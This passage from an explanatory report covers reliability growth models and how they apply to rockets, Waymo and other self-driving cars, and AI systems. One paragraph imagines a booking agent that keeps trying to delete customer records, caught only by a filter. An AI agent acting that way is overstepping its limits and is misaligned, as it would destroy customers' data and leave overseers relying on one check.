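This is much closer than the predictions Guarro described, but it is a weak test. One failure in 15 is compatible with a true rate from 1.5% to 25% (a 90% interval). The method can never predict more than 21/359, or 5.85%, however badly run the programme is. Williams and colleagues also scored the programme after it had ended, and one of the 16 failures they counted was the Centaur failure they were trying to predict. Leaving out Titan IV's flights barely changes the result (15/343, or 4.37%), but the test was still not independent.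 Titan IV also lost another rocket before its Centaur stage had started. A customer would count that flight too, which makes the failure rate 12.5%.

The scores were also wrong about the causes. Software and engineering errors both scored zero, while communication between teams scored worst. In the actual 1999 failure, someone entered an exponent in the flight software as zero instead of one, and the checks did not catch it. Williams and colleagues suggest that the scores no longer applied because different organisations had taken over the programme. Their study is stronger evidence that human error causes most failures than that anyone can predict how often human error will cause them.

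### Errors that could recur with AI systems

Leaving out design errors would be an even more serious mistake for an AI system than for a rocket, because design errors cause nearly all of an AI system's failures. The failure rates of the computers it runs on have almost no effect on whether it gives the right answer.

Developers could also easily repeat the error of treating safeguards as independent. Suppose a booking agent gets 1% of refunds wrong. A second model checks its work and misses 5% of errors, and staff who review the results miss 10% of what remains. Multiplying the three rates gives one wrong refund in 20,000. But suppose that one in ten of the agent's errors is a misreading of the refund policy that the second model shares, and that staff accept the answer because both models agree. About one refund in 1,000 is then wrong, twenty times the calculated rate.

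Benchmark results can mislead in the same way as handbook failure rates, because they come from conditions that are easier than deployment or otherwise different from it. If an agent repeatedly tries to delete customer records and a filter stops it every time, the attempts are evidence that something is wrong with the agent and that customers are relying on the filter alone. The developer might instead cite the clean record as proof of safety, which would repeat the mistake made with the O-rings. A change made for an unrelated reason, such as switching to a cheaper model or following a new privacy rule, can also make the system less safe, as happened with the Shuttle's foam.

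The suggested ratios for uncounted risk do not apply to AI systems, because they come from a handful of rockets and reactors. But heavy use can quickly test a prediction about common failures. An airline that handles and audits 20,000 refunds a week would expect one error under the first calculation and about 20 under the second, so it would know within a week which was closer.

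## How does reliability grow once a system is in use?

When a customer reports a wrong refund, the booking agent's developer can try to find and remove the fault that caused it. If such repairs work, failures become rarer as the system is used more. Engineers call this reliability growth, and it is usually slow. In most test programmes, ten times as much running time cuts the failure rate by a factor of only two to four.

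### Duane's straight line

In 1964, J. T. Duane of General Electric compared the development records of several mechanical and electromechanical systems. After each failure, he divided the total running time by the number of failures so far, then plotted the result against running time with both axes logarithmic. According to *Duane plots*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, the points tended to lie on a straight line, and many engineers have since found the same with other equipment.

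A straight line on this plot means that the expected number of failures follows a power law:

N(t) = a × tᵇ

Here t is the exposure, a sets the scale and b is the growth exponent. If b is 1, failures keep arriving at a steady rate. If b is below 1 they thin out, and if it is above 1 the system is getting worse. Differentiating gives the current failure rate:

rate = a × b × tᵇ⁻¹ = b × N(t) / t

The current rate is therefore b times the average rate to date.

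Suppose a system has failed 10 times in 1,000 hours and b is 0.5. Its average rate is 0.01 failures per hour, and its current rate is half that, 0.005. By 10,000 hours it should have failed about 32 times in all, and its current rate should be about 0.0016. Ten times the use has cut the rate about threefold (√10 ≈ 3.2), and cutting it tenfold would take 100 times the use.

The slope of Duane's line is 1 − b. As a rule of thumb, NIST puts the slope between 0.3 and 0.6 for virtually all programmes of testing and repair, so b lies between 0.4 and 0.7. A slope of 0.3 is typical of an inexperienced team or poorly understood failures, while 0.6 is close to the best anyone achieves.

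Duane's line does not account for chance. The US Army analyst Larry Crow turned it into a statistical model, which JMP's *Crow AMSAA* (2026) traces to a military handbook of 1981. In Crow's version, failures arrive at random and the formula gives only their average rate. The system in the example is expected to fail 32 times in its first 10,000 hours, but any total from about 23 to 41 would be unsurprising.

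### Fitting the exponent

ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, a guide from a maker of reliability software, fits the model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the a and b that make the observed failure times most probable. For n failures at times t₁ to tₙ in a test of length T, the estimate of b, with a correction for small samples, is

b = (n − 1) / [ln(T/t₁) + ln(T/t₂) + … + ln(T/tₙ)]

If failures arrive steadily, the logarithms average 1 and b is near 1. Early failures have large logarithms, so b is small when most failures came early in the test.

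In NIST's example, a system fails eight times in 1,500 hours, at 33, 76, 145, 347, 555, 811, 1,212 and 1,499 hours. The logarithms add up to 12.42, so b is 7/12.42, or 0.563. Without the correction, b would be 8/12.42, or 0.644. ReliaSoft's *Unbiasing Beta for the Crow-AMSAA (NHPP) Model* warns that the uncorrected estimate tends to be too high, particularly in small samples. The average time between failures over the whole test was 188 hours, but with the corrected b, the estimate for the end of the test is 1,500 / (8 × 0.563), or 333 hours.

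Even the corrected estimate is very uncertain. A 90% interval for b runs from 0.32 to 1.06, so a system that was not improving could have produced these eight failures.

The way exposure is measured also matters. Tandem Computers (1996) found that processor time best measured how much testing its software had received, and that calendar time and the number of test cases did not give credible results.

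Jones, in *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, disputes that improvement never stops, as a power law with b below 1 implies. In nine of 14 sets of test data from military handbooks, the failure rate fell briefly, typically for about six failures, and then stayed constant for a long period. In one set of 56 failures, which Crow had used to illustrate growth, the rate roughly halved early on and then hardly changed. The first six failures took 25 hours and the next 44 took 340 hours.

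Four of the 14 sets showed no growth, but all four came from a handbook on test methods, so the engineers may have been measuring the failure rate without repairing anything. Jones also estimates the starting failure rate from the time of the first failure, which depends heavily on luck. Still, the flat stretches he found are a reason not to extend a growth curve far beyond the data.

### Growth models for software

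There are dozens of growth models for software. The Jelinski–Moranda model of 1972 assumes that a program starts with a fixed number of faults, all equally likely to cause a failure, and that programmers remove each fault as soon as it causes one. Each repair therefore lowers the failure rate by the same amount. The Goel–Okumoto model of 1979 has a similar basis but treats the number of failures as random around a smooth curve. The failure rate falls exponentially, and the expected total number of failures approaches a ceiling. The Musa–Okumoto model of 1984 assumes that repairs bring diminishing returns, with each one lowering the failure rate by the same percentage. The total number of failures has no ceiling in this model.

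These models can agree closely on the data and still make very different predictions. Suppose a program has failed about 14 times in its first 1,000 hours and now fails at a rate of 0.01 per hour. All three curves below fit that description:

| Model | Failure rate after t hours | At 1,000 hours | At 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel–Okumoto | 0.02 × e^(−t/1,443) | 0.01 | 0.00002 |
| Musa–Okumoto | 0.02 / (1 + t/1,000) | 0.01 | 0.0018 |
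| Power law, b = 0.71 | 0.01 × (t/1,000)^(−0.29) | 0.01 | 0.0051 |

At 10,000 hours, the highest prediction is more than 250 times the lowest.

It is still unclear which model is best. Tandem Computers compared nine models and found that the simple exponential was the most stable and predicted best. But Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* (2024) argues that there is too little data to be confident that any model consistently beats the others, and that nearly all of the data comes from systems built in the 1960s and 1970s. Littlewood and Strigini advised developers in 1993 to fit several models to their own product, compare the predictions with the failures that follow, and learn which models to trust. This works for short-term predictions, because the developer soon finds out whether they were right.

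Littlewood and Strigini's paper includes failure data from a command-and-control system under test. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total running time grew 11.7-fold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew only 3.6-fold. This corresponds to a b of about 0.47, within NIST's usual range. They attribute the slowdown to differences between faults. Programmers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less.

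### Faults that surface once in 5,000 years

The best-known evidence for this explanation is Edward Adams's 1984 analysis of how often faults in large IBM programs caused trouble for customers. Littlewood and Strigini report that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. In *Limits to Dependability Assurance* (2007), Littlewood puts the share of these "5000-year" bugs at more than 60%. The two figures may use different cut-offs, but both mean that a large share of the faults were almost harmless to any one customer.

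If a fault appears on average once in 5,000 years of use, a customer who runs the program for ten years has a 0.2% chance of seeing it. Across 10,000 installations, however, the same fault will appear about twice a year. The maker will therefore keep receiving reports of new faults long after most customers have stopped noticing any.

Adams found that a small proportion of the faults caused most of the failures, as Fenton and Neil (1999) summarise his result in *Software metrics*. He concluded that customers gained most from fixes for those few faults. For software that had been in use for a long time, he thought the typical customer should usually wait for a problem to occur before installing its fix, because fixes can introduce new errors.

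This explains how a program can have many faults and still be reliable. Littlewood estimates that Windows XP contained more than a million faults, based on its 35 million lines of code and the 30 faults per thousand lines typical of commercial software. Yet the average time between failures had grown from 300 hours with Windows 95 and 98 to about 3,000 hours, even though Windows had become larger.

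### A limit that needs no failure data

In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derived an upper limit on the failure rate from only the number of faults and the amount of use. They assumed that the pattern of use is stable, programmers correct a fault as soon as it causes a failure, and removing one fault doesn't affect the others.

Consider a fault that causes failures at a rate λ. The chance that it has caused no failure during exposure T, and so is still in the program, is e^(−λT). Its expected contribution to the current failure rate is therefore

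λ × e^(−λT)

A fault with a high rate has almost certainly gone, and one with a low rate does little harm. After 1,000 hours, for example:

| The fault causes a failure about once in | Chance that it is still there | Expected contribution per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0.00005 | 0.0000005 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.37 | 0.00037 |
| 100,000 hours | 0.99 | 0.00001 |

To find the worst case, differentiate the contribution with respect to λ and set the result to zero:

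e^(−λT) × (1 − λT) = 0

The solution is λ = 1/T. Substituting it back gives a contribution of 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. No fault can be expected to contribute more than this, whatever its rate, so for N faults

failure rate ≤ N / (eT)

After 10,000 hours, a program that started with 100 faults should fail on average no more than once every 272 hours. Bishop (2002) derived the same limit for the probability of failure after T separate tests.

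With ten times the use, the limit falls to a tenth, a much faster drop than the failure rate shows under a typical power law. So the two can't both hold indefinitely if the number of faults is finite. In the earlier example with b = 0.5, after about 54,000 hours the power law would give a higher failure rate than 100 initial faults could cause.

The true failure rate equals the limit only if every fault has the rate 1/T. If the faults' rates are spread evenly across five orders of magnitude, the true failure rate is about a quarter of the limit. A later paper, Bishop and Bloomfield's *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, gives a tighter limit for faults whose rates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

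Bishop and Bloomfield checked the original limit against several sets of records. In an experiment with three versions of a program, which had 31 faults between them, most of the times between failures were longer than the theory's minimum average. The one time that fell far short came from a fault that a correction had introduced. Telephone switches in the field were sometimes more than ten times better than the limit, but their reliability later dropped, apparently as engineers installed switches at new sites.

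These checks support the mathematics more than its use on release day. In the experiment, the number of faults, N, was already known, and for the switches it was assumed to be 1.5 times the number found. The developer of a new product has to estimate N without that help. The number of faults testers find is also a poor guide to where failures will occur. Fenton and Neil describe a commercial system in which nearly all the faults found before release were in modules that then had almost no failures in use. Those modules may have been tested the most, but nobody had recorded how much testing each one received.

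Mass use can make up for a large number of faults. To guarantee 3,000 hours between failures, a program with a million faults needs about 1.1 billion hours of use, which 100 million computers accumulate in 11 hours. But nobody can repair a million faults in 11 hours. If each fault has to cause d failures before programmers correct it, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to Nd/(eT), where N is the number of faults and T is the total hours of use. With d at 1,000, each of those computers would have to run for about 15 months to give the same guarantee.

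### Growth in rockets

Centaur, an upper stage that has flown on Atlas and Titan rockets since the 1960s, improved so much that its average success rate is misleading. Morse, Putney and Fragola found in *Reliability growth and the caveats of averaging* that the average understated the risk of the first launches by a factor of almost ten and overstated the risk of the latest by more than three. The first launches were therefore roughly 30 times as risky as the latest.

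Forecasting such growth is harder. Everett and Dezfuli (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9*, applied a power law to Falcon 9 after 19 flights:

failure probability on flight T = α × T^(−β)

Here α is the failure probability on the first flight and β is the growth slope, equivalent to Duane's 1 − b. Falcon 9 succeeded on its first 18 flights and failed on the 19th, when a strut in the upper stage's oxygen tank broke at about a fifth of its certified load. The slope that best fit the flight record alone was slightly negative, meaning that the rocket was becoming less reliable. Everett and Dezfuli combined the record with a prior that favoured growth, centred on a slope of 0.45. They based the prior on NIST's range and on estimated slopes of 0.41 for the Shuttle and 0.50 for Atlas V and Delta IV. Those rockets had failed so rarely that their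 records contain little information about the slope.

The resulting forecast was 93.8% reliability on flight 20 and 95% on flight 40. Everett and Dezfuli calculated that Falcon 9 needed 99.3% to meet NASA's target of losing a crew on no more than one ascent in 1,000, assuming the escape system worked 85% of the time. Even if every later flight succeeded, which they thought unlikely, the estimate would not reach 99.3% until flight 129.

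Falcon 9 did much better than the forecast. It flew more than 300 times in a row without a failure in flight, until an upper stage leaked oxygen in July 2024 and left its satellites in too low an orbit. A power law that starts at the forecast for flight 20 and has a slope of 0.45 gives about eight failures in the next 300 flights. The forecast did include a 5% chance that reliability would reach 99.4% or more by flight 40.

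The comparison depends on what counts as a failure. In September 2016 another Falcon 9 exploded on the pad with its satellite during fuelling for an engine test. That loss is missing from the flight record, though a customer would surely count it. On Falcon 9's fourth flight, an engine shut down and a secondary satellite ended up in the wrong orbit. Slingshot counts that flight as a failure, whereas Everett and Dezfuli counted it as a success.

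### Failure by flight number

Slingshot's figures seem to show rapid growth across the new types of rocket that first flew between 2010 and March 2025:

| Flight | Failures, all rockets that flew it | Failure rate | Failures, the 12 rockets that reached flight five |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 40 | 45% | 4 |
| Second | 7 of 26 | 27% | 1 |
| Third | 1 of 18 | 6% | 0 |
| Fourth | 2 of 13 | 15% | 2 |
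| Fifth | 0 of 12 | 0% | 0 |

The failure rates on successive flights describe different groups of rocket types. Some types are missing from the later rows because they were still new, and others because their builders abandoned them after failures. If unreliable types drop out, the failure rate can fall even when no type improves. Suppose that half of all rocket types fail on 10% of flights and half on 80%, and that builders cancel any type after its first failure. The failure rates on the first five flights would be 45%, 23%, 13%, 11% and 10%, much like the real series.

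Real builders are more persistent. In Slingshot's table, 13 of the 18 rockets that failed on their first flight flew again. Comparing only the 26 rockets with at least two flights removes the effect of dropping out between those flights. Of these 26, 13 failed on the first flight and seven on the second. Eight went from failure to success and two from success to failure. If the chance of failure had not changed, a split of eight to two or better would occur about one time in 18. This is fairly good evidence of real improvement after the first flight.

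The evidence is weaker for later flights. The 12 rockets that reached flight five failed on four of their 12 first flights but on only three of their next 48. Their builders might have cancelled them if they had failed more often, so the low rate partly reflects which rockets survived. All 12 succeeded on their fifth flight, but that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%. Virgin Orbit's air-launched rocket, LauncherOne, succeeded on flights two to five and failed on its sixth, after which the company went bankrupt. H3's second failure also followed a run of successes.

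The Aerospace Corporation faces the same shortage of data when it predicts launch reliability. Only one of the small rockets in its records has made more than 20 flights.

### When growth stalls or reverses

Design changes can undo earlier progress. Morse and colleagues traced several Centaur failures to changes engineers made to improve the stage or adapt it to new rockets. The smooth curve for the whole Centaur family was an average of separate growth curves, one for each configuration. The Shuttle's risk also fell in steps and sometimes rose.

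A system that keeps changing will keep failing, because changes introduce new faults. Suppose an agent handles a million requests a week, and each weekly update introduces two faults that each cause one failure before programmers fix them. The agent's failure rate will settle at about two per million requests, however long it stays in service. The developer can lower that rate only by introducing fewer faults, catching more of them before release, or updating less often relative to use.

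A repair can introduce a new fault. If one in five does, 100 original faults will eventually lead to about 125 repairs (100 / 0.8). The new faults have also been exposed to less use. In Bishop and Bloomfield's calculation, a fault that entered the program 100 hours ago could contribute as much to the failure rate as 100 original faults do after 10,000 hours. Updates that reach every user at once are especially risky. Thimbleby cites a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million PCs on 19 July 2024.

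New conditions of use can also expose old faults, as Ariane 5's flight path did. Bishop and Bloomfield expect reliability to follow a saw-tooth pattern, dropping with each new kind of use and then recovering. If the booking agent starts handling hotel reservations after a year of airline refunds, its developer should count the hotel requests separately, because the large number of refunds could hide a high failure rate on hotel requests.

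Developers can repair only the failures they hear about. In *Software Reliability and Dependability*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) observed that users of office software often blame themselves when it fails, and that makers carry known bugs over into the next release. If users report only one failure in 100, and each report leads to a repair, Bishop and Bloomfield's limit becomes 100 times higher. A drop in reporting can also look like growth in reliability. If users go from reporting 50% of failures to reporting 10%, the recorded failure rate falls to a fifth of what it was, even though the system has not changed.

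## Do self-driving cars show the same growth?

Self-driving cars show the same growth only in some cases. In California road tests from 2017 to 2019, people took over from Cruise's and Pony AI's cars less often per mile as time went on, but Waymo's and Zoox's records show no clear trend. Waymo has since driven many miles with nobody at the wheel. Its cars crash much less often than human drivers, but their crash rate barely changed over the latest 92 million miles. Some failures also continued after Waymo said it had fixed them.

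### California's test drives

California lets companies test self-driving cars on public roads with a person in the driver's seat, and requires them to report every disengagement, whether the technology failed or the driver took control to stay safe. The reports also give each car's monthly mileage in autonomous mode, so anyone can calculate disengagements per mile. Companies have had to give exact dates since December 2017, when both analyses below begin.

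Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, followed the 482 cars that four companies tested up to November 2019. Their model multiplies each car's daily mileage by a company-wide rate that can change over time, and they fitted several growth curves to that rate. Pan and colleagues took the same companies' 479 disengagements but added up each company's cars month by month. In their model,

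expected disengagements in month t = miles driven × e^(α + βt)

The rate therefore changes by the same percentage every month, and a negative β means improvement.

| Company | Disengagements | Rate per 1,000 miles, start to end (Hong, Min and colleagues) | Change per month (Pan and colleagues) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 154 | 0.2 to 0.05 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 10 to 0.1 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
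| Waymo | 224 | 0.1 to 0.05 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.6 throughout | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Cruise is the clearest case of growth. By both methods' estimates, its disengagement rate fell about four- to sixfold in two years. Pony AI also improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove only about ten miles a day.

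Hong, Min and colleagues describe Waymo's rate as having halved, but the published parameters of their fitted curve give a rate of about 0.08 at the start, 0.09 after eight months and 0.06 at the end, a smaller fall than they describe. Pan and colleagues found no clear trend. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as the simplest random model predicts, and with the margin of error widened to reflect this, the two-year change could have been anything from a 70% fall to a 28% rise.

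Zoox drove fewer than 98,000 miles, so its rate could have more than halved or more than tripled even though its line is flat. The fits for all four companies model the rate by date instead of by miles driven, so they don't give a growth exponent to compare with the usual 0.4 to 0.7.

### Why disengagements are a weak stand-in for crashes

A disengagement depends on a person's decision. Nervous drivers take over more often than relaxed ones, so a company can lower its disengagement rate by telling drivers to wait a little longer before taking over. Pan and colleagues point out that the count also misses any dangerous moment in which the driver did not take over.

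The reports also omit the driving speed and the type of road, which Hong, Min and colleagues would have liked to include. If a company moved its tests from a city centre to quiet suburbs, its disengagement rate would probably fall even if the software stayed the same. Disengagements that prevent a crash count the same as those that are merely cautious. The measure no longer applies once a company removes the driver.

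Incident counts have not clearly shown whether self-driving cars are becoming more reliable either. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) combines incidents from a public database with the 23.4 million autonomous miles that companies reported in California from December 2020 to November 2024. The rate averaged 1.67 incidents per million miles, or about 39 incidents in all. The fitted trend was downward, but if the true rate were constant, chance would still produce a trend at least that steep, up or down, about 27% of the time. The incidents also came from several states, while the miles came only from California.

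### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

Waymo publishes both its crashes and its driverless miles, which makes it the best case for a proper test. By June 2026 its record covered five urban areas. Waymo compares its rates with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
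| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo builds the benchmark from police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties it serves, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. Because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, it divides the human rate for those crashes by 0.68. It doesn't make this correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

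These choices matter a great deal in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, put the human rate there at 1.27 for 2022 to 2024. Correcting for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference is probably due to geography, because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area and Waymo weights its figure towards the busy streets it serves. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction alone explains nearly all of the difference.

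Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, read companies' accounts of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was slightly higher than the human rate in Austin, though the Austin comparison rests on two crashes.

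Insurance claims show a similar pattern. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The insurer Swiss Re has done such work with Waymo, so this evidence is less independent than the study by Teoh and colleagues, who still had to rely on Waymo for its mileage figures.

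Part of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars rather than driving skill. In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo car had no one in it, so there were fewer people to hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined federal crash reports from every company that files them. Driverless cars' crashes injured people less often than human drivers' crashes did, and Jang attributes about 42% of that gap to empty cars.

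### Has Waymo's crash rate fallen?

A self-driving car can be much safer than a human driver without improving over time. Waymo's advantage has hardly changed in a year. It had 79% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers over its first 96 million miles, as EVMagz reported, and 82% fewer over its first 271 million. Both figures are averages over the whole record, so a recent change may not show up in them.

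Subtracting the totals up to December 2025 from the totals up to June 2026 isolates the recent miles. The crash totals come from multiplying the published rates by the miles in each city. The table covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, because the December figures omit Atlanta. The calculation assumes that Waymo did not revise its older counts in the meantime.

| | To December 2025 | January to June 2026 | Growth exponent (90% interval) |
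|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | 170.7 million | 92.0 million | |
| Injury crashes | 122 (0.71 per million miles) | 54 (0.59) | 0.85 (0.68–1.06) |
| Airbag crashes | 48 (0.28) | 30 (0.33) | 1.13 (0.82–1.51) |
| Serious-injury crashes | 3 (0.02) | 0 | Too few to estimate |

If crashes follow a power law, two totals are enough to estimate the exponent:

b = ln(N₂/N₁) / ln(t₂/t₁)

For injury crashes, N rises from 122 to 176 while t rises from 170.7 to 262.7 million miles, so b is ln(176/122) / ln(262.7/170.7), or 0.85. A value of 1 would mean no improvement. Waymo had 54 injury crashes and 30 airbag crashes in those six months. If b had been 0.5, a typical value for test programmes, it would have had about 29 injury crashes and 12 airbag crashes.

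The injury rate may have fallen a little, but the airbag rate shows no sign of falling. Nobody died or was seriously hurt in the crashes that Waymo has classified for the half-year. Even at the earlier rate, there was about a one-in-five chance of no deaths or serious injuries in those cities, and some cases may still be awaiting a police report.

There is better evidence of an earlier improvement. The yearly figures from Teoh and colleagues work out to six injury crashes in about 9 million miles in 2023 and eight in about 40 million miles in 2024. If the rate had not changed, a split this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. The rate for all the crashes they counted also fell, from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles, but chance could explain that. A quick early gain followed by a long flat stretch would match what Jones found in military test data. But the two series can't be joined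 to prove this pattern, because Waymo counts any alleged injury and Teoh and colleagues excluded minor incidents.

One reason for a flat line is that Waymo can fix only its own software. Teoh and colleagues judged that its cars were the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes, and possibly in another five. If that is right, eliminating those mistakes would have prevented at most 16% of the crashes. Rear-end collisions account for 34 of the 80 airbag crashes up to June 2026, and in the more severe rear-end crashes that Jang studied, driverless cars hit another vehicle about an eighth as often as they were hit. Better software can still help cars avoid crashes that other people's mistakes would cause. Waymo has had 12 airbag crashes at intersections, compared with the 241 expected from the human benchmark.

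Judgments about blame need some caution because the companies write the crash accounts. Jang had a language model read them, and it identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had done the hitting. Teoh and colleagues read the accounts themselves, but they also had to start from the companies' wording.

Changes in reporting rules can also make reliability appear to grow when it hasn't. In June 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, stopped requiring reports of many trivial bumps. Total reported crashes per mile will therefore fall at that point even if the cars did not get safer. Crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags must still be reported, so their rates are better for comparisons over time.

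**New cities.** Expansion can hide reliability growth by moving miles to places with higher crash rates. This happened to a small extent in early 2026, when a larger share of Waymo's driving was in Los Angeles, the city where its injury-crash rate was highest. At each city's earlier rate, Waymo would have had about 69 injury crashes over the new miles. It had 54, which is 22% fewer. Without adjusting for the shift toward Los Angeles, the decrease was 18%. Chance could still explain the entire decrease.

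Atlanta is the newest of the five areas. Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes there in 8.6 million miles, or 0.81 per million miles, slightly less than in Los Angeles. The crash rate therefore did not return to an early, dangerous level when Waymo opened a new city, though with only seven crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.5 per million miles. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so it does not show whether the same is true on freeways.

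**Assumed curves.** Forecasts that take a growth slope from other industries can go badly wrong. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (Perrone, 2024) applies the power law to self-driving cars with assumed values. In one example, the cars start with a failure rate of 0.01 per mile, each fatal failure kills two people, and the growth slope is 0.5. They would need 4 trillion miles to reach one death per 100 million miles. Changing the slope to 0.3 raises this to about 10²¹ miles. Waymo's rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was about one per 90 million miles after only 271 million miles. Perrone was considering cars that can drive anywhere, which Waymo's cannot, but the example shows how heavily the answer depends on numbers that nobody had measured.

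### Recalls as repairs

When Waymo finds a safety fault, it often files a recall with NHTSA and updates the software on every affected car. In a growth model, each recall is a repair that should stop that failure. Two of Waymo's most serious recurring problems did not follow this pattern.

The first concerned school buses. US drivers must stop when buses are letting children on or off, but Waymo's cars in Atlanta and Austin repeatedly drove past them. The recall covers software released from 20 August 2025 until just before the release of 5 November, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. An update may therefore have introduced the fault.

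On 5 November, Waymo told Austin's school district that it had updated its software to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses. The district recorded five more violations soon afterwards (Community Impact, *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses*, 2025). On 17 November, Waymo told the district that the fault was fixed, but the 20th citation of the school year followed on 1 December. Waymo still considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service near schools (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). It filed the recall that month, and by late January the district had documented 23 incidents (Education Week, 2026).

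NHTSA opened an inquiry into the repair in November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator found that most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025. The repair therefore did not eliminate the failure. It may still have made the failure rarer, since the period after the repair is about four times as long as the one before it, and Waymo's fleet grew in the meantime. Checking this would require a count of how often the cars met a stopped school bus, and no such count is public.

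The second problem arose on freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use during the period Teoh and colleagues studied. In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Some had driven past ramp closure signs and into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

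The same kind of failure recurred in November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three cars drove into closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions. A fourth tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

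Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice on the same day, once for entering closed freeway lanes and once for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes and says Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways until it had a final fix. The June and November failures may have different software causes, but they look alike to someone watching from the road.

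The school-bus fault caused at least 23 failures in one city. Bishop and Bloomfield's upper limit on how much a fault adds to the failure rate is therefore at least 23 times as high for this fault as for one repaired after its first failure. The freeway failures fit their saw-tooth pattern, in which a new kind of use exposes new faults. But nobody outside Waymo can plot the failure rate on freeways without separate mileage figures for them.

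The school-bus and closed-lane failures don't appear in the crash rates because Waymo reported no collisions from either. Waymo's record is steady and good if only crashes count as failures, but its recalls show that its cars kept driving where the law forbids it after at least one attempted fix.

### Cruise and Tesla

Cruise had the clearest improvement in disengagements, which measure how often test drivers took over, and by the end of 2019 its rate was about the same as Waymo's. In October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which then dragged her. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month, and its owner, General Motors, ended funding for its robotaxis in December 2024. The improvement in disengagements was real, but it did not show how a car would behave after hitting someone.

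Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, 38 of them in 2023, but could not calculate a crash rate without usable mileage. A careless search of the federal data can miss these crashes, because Cruise listed a remote operator for its driverless cars, whereas Waymo lists "none". Jang found that counting only "none" as driverless yields 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024, 455 of them Waymo's. A history of driverless cars based on that count would leave out Cruise, the company that failed, much as a launch table's later rows leave out a rocket type that has been cancelled.

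Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car. Teoh and colleagues noted in July 2026 that companies other than Waymo published little or no mileage data, and that no national rule required them to. Their crash data end six months before Tesla's service opened. Outsiders can use Tesla's crash reports to see what kinds of crashes its cars have, but to test for growth they would also need its monthly mileage, with supervised and unsupervised driving counted separately, because an employee who prevents a crash makes the software look better than it is.

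## Do language models and AI agents show the same growth?

Nobody outside the AI companies can yet tell whether a language model or an agent fails less often the longer people use it. To tell, they would need a count of one system's failures and a measure of its use, like Waymo's crashes and miles, and public records of AI errors rarely include both. The available evidence is mixed. Successive models can finish much longer tasks and break fewer rules in tests, but the most detailed study of repeated runs found only small gains in reliability over two years.

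### Incident totals

The AI Incident Database collects media reports of harm involving AI. The database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56.4% more than in 2023, and 362 in 2025, according to RockCyber, a security consultancy that cites the AI Index. TechRound reports 346 for 2025 from the same database. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that editors keep adding incidents to past years, so a total depends partly on when someone looks it up.

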